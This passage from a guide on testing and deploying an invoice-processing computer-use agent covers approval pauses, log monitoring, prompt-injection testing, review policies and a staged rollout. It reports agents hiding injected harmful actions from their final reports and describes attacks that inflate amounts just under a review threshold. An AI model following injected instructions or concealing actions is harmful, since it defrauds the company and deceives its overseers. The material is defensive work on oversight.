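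The program may also fail to pause for approval at the right moment when one reply contains several actions. To test whether its program follows Anthropic's advice to check before each action, the invented company feeds it a prepared reply that enters an amount, clicks "Save" and takes a screenshot. The program should enter the amount, then pause before the click. If the clerk refuses, it should also cancel the rest of the reply. A simpler program can tell Anthropic's model to request only one action at a time, but this makes the work slower.

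OpenAI also gave Operator a watch mode, which paused the agent on sensitive sites such as email services if the user became inactive or left the page. Watch mode could not detect that a user was looking at the screen without reading it. It would also defeat the purpose of processing invoices overnight, because a user would have to be present whenever the agent was on a sensitive site.

Confirmations work best for rare actions that are hard to undo and easy to check, such as a single large invoice. For routine drafts, limiting what the agent can do protects the company more.

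### Logs and hidden actions

People who read only the agent's final message may not notice an attack. In the public competition, Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and in roughly half of those cases its reply also met the test's conditions for hiding the action. So even if the agent's report that it entered an invoice looks honest, the agent may have done something else too.

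A complete log would contain the harmful action, but someone has to find it. Dziemian and colleagues argue that agents' logs are too long and complex for people to inspect effectively. At 20 screenshots per invoice, a clerk at the invented company would have to look through 4,000 a week. The company's program should search the log instead and alert a person when the agent opens an unexpected window, changes more than one draft during a task, or tries something that the accounting program refuses. Refused actions deserve attention even though they do no damage, because they may be the only sign of an attack.

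The company can test whether the clerks would notice an unauthorised change by staging one in another supplier's draft without warning them. If nobody finds it before the finance manager approves that week's drafts, the log might help explain a loss but wouldn't prevent one. The logs also need protection because they contain pictures of financial records.

### The invented company's attack results

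The tester works through 40 scenarios, with up to 15 attempts at each. With no safeguard except the model's own training, the agent tries to do what the attacker wants in ten of them. In six of these, the attacker wants the agent to approve a draft, change bank details or send data to a website, and the account's permissions or the network rules block the action. In the other four, the agent saves a draft with an inflated amount.

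The injection classifier catches two of those four attacks. A third puts the amount above $5,000, so the draft goes to a clerk, who compares it with the invoice and corrects it. The fourth reaches the finance manager's list.

The tester chose the 40 scenarios, and a real attacker would choose differently, so one successful attack among them doesn't mean that 2.5% of attacks would succeed. For the same reason, the company can't calculate a confidence bound as it did for ordinary invoices, and the zero-failure rule wouldn't have applied even if every attack had failed.

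The company learns more by letting the tester continue with the attack that worked. Once the tester knows about the $5,000 limit, the attack works again at $4,990. In the test, the loss on a single invoice never exceeds the limit without a clerk seeing the draft. But the same supplier could send another invoice the following week, so the company also needs a check on each supplier's monthly total.

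## Deciding whether to deploy and when to test again

The invented company has measured its agent's accuracy, consistency and resistance to attack, and the approver now has to use those results to decide whether to deploy it. Many organisations that already use agents decided with much less evidence.

### How organisations decide in practice

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 teams that had deployed AI agents and surveyed 306 people who build them for *Measuring Agents in Production*. Their main survey results cover 86 responses about agents in production or in a pilot. Only 39% compared their agent with an alternative, such as existing software or a person, and 26% said no meaningful comparison existed. Fifteen of the 20 teams interviewed had no benchmark set (a fixed collection of tasks with known answers) and relied on user feedback, monitoring, and A/B tests, which give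 different users different versions and compare the results.

The sample is small and not representative. The researchers found many participants through their own networks and events, and most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas. Every survey question was optional, so some percentages come from far fewer than 86 answers. The researchers collected the data from April to November 2025 and advise against treating them as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. The main analysis covers only agents that had reached a pilot or production, so it can't show whether better testing helps an agent reach either stage.

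Some teams skipped benchmarks because good test cases took months to collect and label, and others because their customers' requirements differed too much for one test set. Many teams also supervised their agents closely, with 68% of the agents taking at most ten steps before a person stepped in. Checking every result can make up for a missing test set. But the invented company wants its clerks to check only a quarter of the invoices, so it needs evidence about the rest before it starts.

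A comparison with people is easier to arrange. The company has its clerks type the 300 held-out invoices under normal conditions, and they get 294 right, or 98%. Each invoice takes them about five minutes, so the weekly 200 take about 17 hours. The agent has to improve on either the accuracy or the hours without doing much worse on the other.

### Choosing how much to review

In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose a procedure for working out how much human review an agent needs. Most of them work at Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations to AI developers. The procedure, called READY (Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment), evaluates the agent together with the people who check its work, because an agent that is right 80% of the time may be usable if people can tell which cases are likely to be wrong.

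1. The tester defines success for one job. Each run either succeeds or fails, and the definition can cover how the agent worked as well as its final answer.
2. The tester runs the agent on representative cases and saves the results, along with any signal that could help people choose what to review.
3. Using only some of the cases, called development cases, the tester compares possible oversight policies and picks the cheapest one that meets the target.
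4. The tester freezes that policy.
5. The tester applies it to held-out cases. The agent qualifies only if the lower confidence bound reaches the target.

If the agent fails, the tester can't adjust the policy and try again on the same held-out cases. A new policy needs new cases.

For a policy that reviews work after the agent has finished, the reliability of the whole system is

R = c·a + (1 − c)·h,

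where c is the share of cases accepted without review, a is the success rate of those cases, and h is the success rate of the cases that people review. Accepting more cases saves staff time but usually lowers a, because the extra cases are ones the agent was more likely to get wrong. The value of h can change too. People see a harder mix than average, so a clerk's accuracy on ordinary invoices may be a poor guide to it.

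The tester can compare many policies for reviewing finished work after running the agent once, because the review doesn't change what the agent did. But the tester has to run the agent again under each policy that lets a person step in partway, because if a clerk refuses a click, the agent does something different from then on.

### The trial on clinical audits

Chatrath and colleagues tried READY on 16 agent systems and 750 clinical audits. In one audit, the agent had to search a patient's record and decide whether the patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It gave a verdict and a percentage confidence. The policy accepted verdicts above a confidence cut-off and sent the others to a human reviewer.

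The researchers used 375 development cases to choose each system's cut-off and the other 375 cases to qualify it. The target was 76% reliability, but they chose cut-offs that reached 81% on the development cases, because a cut-off that barely meets the target on one set tends to miss it on the next. Across all the targets they tried, 95% of the policies qualified with this margin, compared with 46% without it.

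| System | Accuracy without review (development cases) | Share reviewed | Estimated reliability | Lower bound | Result at 76% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% | 79.7% | Qualifies |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% | Qualifies |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% | Does not qualify |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 90.0% | 90.0% | Qualifies only because people review everything |

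GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate, but GPT-5.4 needed about a third more review. Sonnet 5's stated confidence better separated its correct verdicts from its wrong ones. GLM-5.2's point estimate met the target, but its lower bound did not. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave only five different confidence values in the whole trial, so the only usable cut-off was one that sent every case to review.

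No clinician reviewed any of these audits. The researchers assumed that reviewers would reach the right verdict 90% of the time, and the comparison depends heavily on that number. If reviewers were always right, the required review rates would be nearly equal, at 27.2% for GPT-5.4 and 25.6% for Sonnet 5. If reviewers were right 80% of the time, the rates would be 68.8% and 41.6%. An organisation should measure its own reviewers' accuracy before it uses such figures to choose an agent.

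The size of the gap also depends on which cut-offs each system's confidence values allow. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate, and Qwen's confidence predicted its mistakes better. But Qwen needed a review rate of 61.9%, compared with 33.9% for MiniMax, because Qwen's nearest available cut-off went well beyond the target. Chatrath and colleagues therefore recommend comparing systems over a range of targets.

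Self-reported confidence has another weakness for an agent that reads text from strangers. A planted instruction that makes the agent enter a false amount could also make it report 100% confidence. The audits did not test this or involve operating a desktop, so the trial supports READY as a method but provides little evidence about how much review an invoice agent would need.

### The decision on the invoice agent

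The invented company chose its review rule on 300 practice invoices and fixed it before running the 300 held-out ones. An invoice goes to a clerk if:

- the agent asks for help or rates its confidence below the cut-off;
- the amount is above $5,000;
- the injection classifier raises an alarm.

The amount limit and the classifier don't depend on the agent's confidence, so a hijacked agent can't avoid them by claiming to be sure.

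The rule accepted 225 of the held-out invoices without review, and 223 of those were correct. Clerks reviewed the other 75, and 73 were correct afterwards. This gives

R = 0.75 × 99.1% + 0.25 × 97.3% = 98.7%.

In total, 296 of the 300 invoices were correct. The lower confidence bound is about 97%, which is above the 95% pass mark. The clerks reviewed 25% of the invoices, or 50 a week, which is the maximum allowed. An employee logged in with the agent's account and confirmed that the account could not make a payment. The agent meets all three pass marks.

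On its own, the agent made 24 mistakes. The review rule sent 22 of them to the clerks, who corrected 20. If the clerks had checked a random quarter of the invoices instead, they would have seen about six of the mistakes, and accuracy would have been at most about 94%.

A real company should not expect its rule to work this well. The invented agent's error rate is 8% overall and 0.9% among accepted invoices. In the clinical trial, Sonnet 5's error rate was about 28% on the development cases and still about 16% on the held-out cases that its rule accepted.

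The result also depends on the clerks staying alert. A cautious calculation, like the one in the clinical trial, takes the lower bound for the accepted invoices (97.2%) and then finds the lowest value of h that still meets the pass mark:

0.75 × 97.2% + 0.25 × h = 95%, so h is about 88%.

The agent got 53 of the 75 reviewed invoices right by itself. For 88% of the invoices to end up right, the clerks have to correct about 60% of the other 22. They corrected 91% in this test, but they knew the results would decide whether the company deployed the agent. In the earlier exercise with planted errors, they caught 14 of 20, or 70%. That would be enough, but the sample was so small that their true rate could be below 60%.

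The approver decides to deploy the agent, but only to prepare drafts and only on these conditions:

- The agent keeps its own account, which can save drafts but can't approve them, make payments or change bank details.
- The company uses the review rule exactly as tested.
- The finance manager gets a monthly report of suppliers whose totals are unusually high, because the attack test showed that an inflated amount of $4,990 could get past the clerks.
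- A script lists any draft that the agent changed but did not create. The accounting program can't stop the agent from overwriting a clerk's draft, so a clerk must be able to restore it from a backup before the manager approves the batch.
- The clerks take another test with planted errors in the first month, with 60 errors instead of 20.
- One named manager is responsible for the agent and can switch it off.
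- The approval expires after three months.

The written decision also records who accepted the use of financial records, since some developers advise against it.

The agent saves time but has no clear advantage in accuracy. The agent with review got 296 invoices right and the clerks alone got 294, a difference that could easily be chance. If checking an invoice takes two minutes, 50 reviews take less than two hours a week, compared with 17 hours of typing. The company should plan for some variation, since reviews could reach about 60 in a busy week even if the average stays at 50.

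### Faults that a total score hides

Suppose the permission check had instead found that any account able to save drafts could also make payments. The agent would then be unfit for this job, however accurate it was, because it could be hijacked and could make payments. Yet a company that graded it out of 100 in eight areas might give it 95 in seven of them and 0 for permissions, and the average of 83 would look like a good result.

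*AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with gates, which are minimum requirements that a high total can't offset. It rates one released version of an agent on 40 capabilities and places it on one of eight levels, from 0 to 7 stripes. It separately records the strength of the evidence for each rating.

The basics gate covers simple requirements, such as documenting the agent's purpose and keeping passwords and keys out of the published code. An agent that fails any of them gets 0 stripes. The safety gate includes limits on how long a run can last and controls on consequential actions. To earn more than two stripes, an agent must also pass a demonstration gate, which requires the developer to show the main safety behaviours in actual runs rather than only in documents or code.

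Naik and colleagues applied the model to 30 public agents, using language models to rate their code and documentation. Seventeen agents got one stripe and one got two. For the other 12, the evidence didn't include the files needed to determine the level. When the language models rated the same evidence again, 27 of the 30 results stayed the same, but only 11 of 22 did when the evidence was different. Naik and colleagues say that nobody has yet validated the levels and that they aren't meant for deciding whether to accept an agent for deployment. An approver can still borrow the idea of gates.

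In *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) propose a profile that is closer to what an approver needs, because it describes one agent as one institution has set it up. Hsu is a former acting head of the US agency that supervises national banks. Each profile makes a limited claim that the agent works reliably under four stated conditions: how independently it acts, the setting it works in, the actions it may and may not take, and the controls around it.

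A profile also sets floors, which are conditions the agent must meet however well it performs on average. For example, the floors for an agent that sorts alerts about possible financial crime include never inventing a fact in a draft report and never attempting to contact a customer. If the agent fails either one, the institution can't issue the profile.

Hsu and colleagues classify an agent's independence by what people do in practice. If the settings require a person to approve every important action but the logs show that people approve everything by reflex, the agent counts as more independent than its settings suggest. The invented company could check for this by recording how long its clerks spend on each draft and how often they change one.

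The profiles are a working draft and have not yet been tried with real institutions. The proposal also acknowledges that institutions have an incentive to classify their own agents favourably. It includes testing by an independent assessor but doesn't settle who would qualify.

| Method | What it judges | What blocks approval or a higher level | Evidence for the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| READY | An agent and its human reviewers on one job | A lower bound below the target | One trial on clinical audits, with assumed review results |
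| AgentStripes | One released version of an agent | A failed gate | A first application to 30 public agents, without validation |
| Agent Reliability Profile | One agent as an institution has set it up | A failed floor | Worked examples only |

READY's main measure can also hide a serious fault because it counts every failure equally, whether an invoice is wrong by $2 or by $4,000. Chatrath and colleagues allow an organisation to add a limit on severe losses, such as a maximum average loss in the worst 1% of cases. With 300 invoices, the worst 1% is only three, so one unusual mistake could decide the result. When there are so few cases, they recommend reporting that the evidence is insufficient rather than relaxing the limit. The invented company instead limits the possible loss directly by sending every invoice above $5,000 to a clerk.

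### Government guidance

The public frameworks that Hsu and colleagues review mostly describe how to manage risk and leave each organisation to set its own pass mark. The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, describes how to govern, map, measure and manage risks, but it sets no metric or threshold. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems but does not define degrees of autonomy. In April 2026, US banking regulators excluded generative and agentic AI from their guidance on model risk and told banks to rely on their wider risk-management practices.

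In July 2026, Singapore's financial regulator published a reference model, written with companies in the industry, that is more specific to agents. Before an agent acts, a control system checks who the agent is, what authority it has, and whether the action is within the institution's limits. The system also keeps a log that reveals tampering. The invented company's account permissions and network rules provide some of these controls.

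Hsu and colleagues are promoting their own framework, so they have a reason to emphasise gaps in the others. The gap still matters to whoever approves the deployment, because an organisation can name an owner, list the risks and hold regular reviews while its agent gets a third of its invoices wrong. The frameworks help a company decide who is responsible and what to write down, but the company has to supply the numbers itself.

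NIST is also working on security evaluations and on ways to identify agents and define what they may do. According to a separate NIST report, AI systems are hard to monitor after deployment, partly because their behaviour can drift and their logs may be spread over several places.

### A staged rollout

Teams Pan and colleagues interviewed often gave an agent to their own employees first, because mistakes mattered less there and experts were nearby. The invented company's agent is already internal, so the company limits harm in other ways.

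| Stage | What the agent does | Who checks the work | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1–2 | Enters copies of all 400 current invoices in the test program while clerks enter the originals | Clerks apply the review rule, and a script compares the results with their own entries | At most 12 wrong after review |
| Weeks 3–6 | Saves 50 drafts a week in the live program, all for amounts under $1,000 | A clerk checks every draft | No forbidden action, and no new kind of error that the rule would miss |
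| From week 7 | Handles all 200 invoices a week | Clerks follow the review rule, and an accountant samples the accepted drafts | The company renews the approval every three months |

The limit is 12 errors because the lower confidence bound is just above the 95% pass mark with 388 of 400 invoices correct, and just below it with 387. This stage is the first in which real suppliers' details reach the model's developer, so the company has to settle any questions about data before the stage begins.

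From week 7, nobody compares most of the drafts with their invoices. The company can't count on suppliers to report mistakes, because an overpaid supplier may keep quiet. Pan and colleagues describe teams that send low-confidence results to experts and also check a random sample of the high-confidence ones. The invented company does the same. Each week, an accountant from outside the clerks' team checks 20 randomly chosen drafts that the rule accepted, which makes 80 every four weeks.

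If the accountant finds three or more wrong drafts in four weeks, the agent stops. At the error rate measured in the test, this would happen by chance less than 4% of the time. If the error rate among accepted drafts rose to 6%, overall accuracy would fall just below 95%, and the check would catch this in a given four-week period about 87% of the time.

The company writes down its other stop conditions before the first live invoice:

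- The agent makes a payment, approves a draft, changes bank details or contacts an outside address. One case is enough, because the company approved the agent on the understanding that these actions were impossible.
- The accounting program or the network blocks an attempt at one of these actions. The agent stays off until someone has found the cause.
- Clerks catch fewer than 60% of the planted errors in a monthly test.
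- More than 60 invoices need review in two consecutive weeks.

The responsible manager stops the agent by disabling its account, and the clerks go back to entering invoices by hand. They can do this only if the company has kept about 17 hours a week of trained staff time available. If it has moved those clerks to other work, the manager will be under pressure to keep a faulty agent running. The company should also rehearse stopping the agent mid-batch, since somebody has to find out which invoices it has already entered.

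### When to test again

READY ties each result to the versions of the agent, environment and scoring rules that produced it. The part that changes determines what the organisation has to repeat.

| What changes | Example at the invented company | What the company does |
|---|---|---|
| The target, the cost of review or an assumption about reviewers | The pass mark rises from 95% to 98% | Recalculates from the saved results |
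| The definition of success | The due date must now match too | Rescores the saved runs if they include the due date, and otherwise runs the agent again |
| The agent, its program, its tools, its environment or the kinds of case | A new model, new instructions, an update to the accounting program or invoices from a new country | Runs the agent again and repeats the qualification |

Raising the pass mark to 98% would make the invented agent fail on its existing results, because its lower bound is about 97%. The company might then want to send more invoices to its clerks. It could use the practice invoices to choose a stricter rule, but it would need new held-out invoices to test whether the agent passes with that rule.

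READY requires a full rerun only after a material change, and people will disagree about what is material. Even a new button colour may be material for a computer-use agent, because cosmetic changes to the screen made Claude less reliable in experiments by Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues. Rerunning 300 invoices would cost between about $33 and $213 at the model prices in *cua-speedrun*, if each invoice took as much work as a benchmark task. That is cheap compared with a month of wrong drafts, although the clerks would also have to review their share of the results.

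When a tool changes, a company may have to repeat more than the accuracy test. Anthropic's older tool took one action per reply, while the newer one can take several. If the invented company had built its program for the older tool, with a pause for a clerk after each reply, switching to the newer one could let the agent save a draft before the clerk saw the completed form.

An ordinary accuracy test might show no problem, because the permissions could stay the same and the drafts could be just as accurate. The company therefore has to move the pause to before each action, rerun the agent, and repeat its test of the approval step. Saved runs can't replace that test, because they don't show what the agent would do after a refusal.

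A developer may also change the model without changing the product's name, as OpenAI did with Operator in 2025. The invented company's program already logs the model version, and the program should stop if the version changes unexpectedly. One team that Pan and colleagues interviewed kept older models running beside newer ones because upgrades could break its agents. The invented company can do the same for as long as the developer offers the old version, and switch only after the new one has passed testing.

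An approval should expire even if the software stays the same, because suppliers redesign their invoices, clerks get used to approving drafts, and attackers find new wording. The example profiles by Hsu and colleagues last one month, while Naik and colleagues call for reassessing a result before reusing it after 12 months. The invented company's approval lasts three months, as a compromise. At each renewal, the company tests the agent on 300 recent invoices and has the tester try new attacks.

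If the accounting program updates itself overnight, the agent should not run that night. Before opening the first invoice, the company's program can compare the accounting program's version number with the one in the approval. If they differ, it can leave the batch for the clerks.
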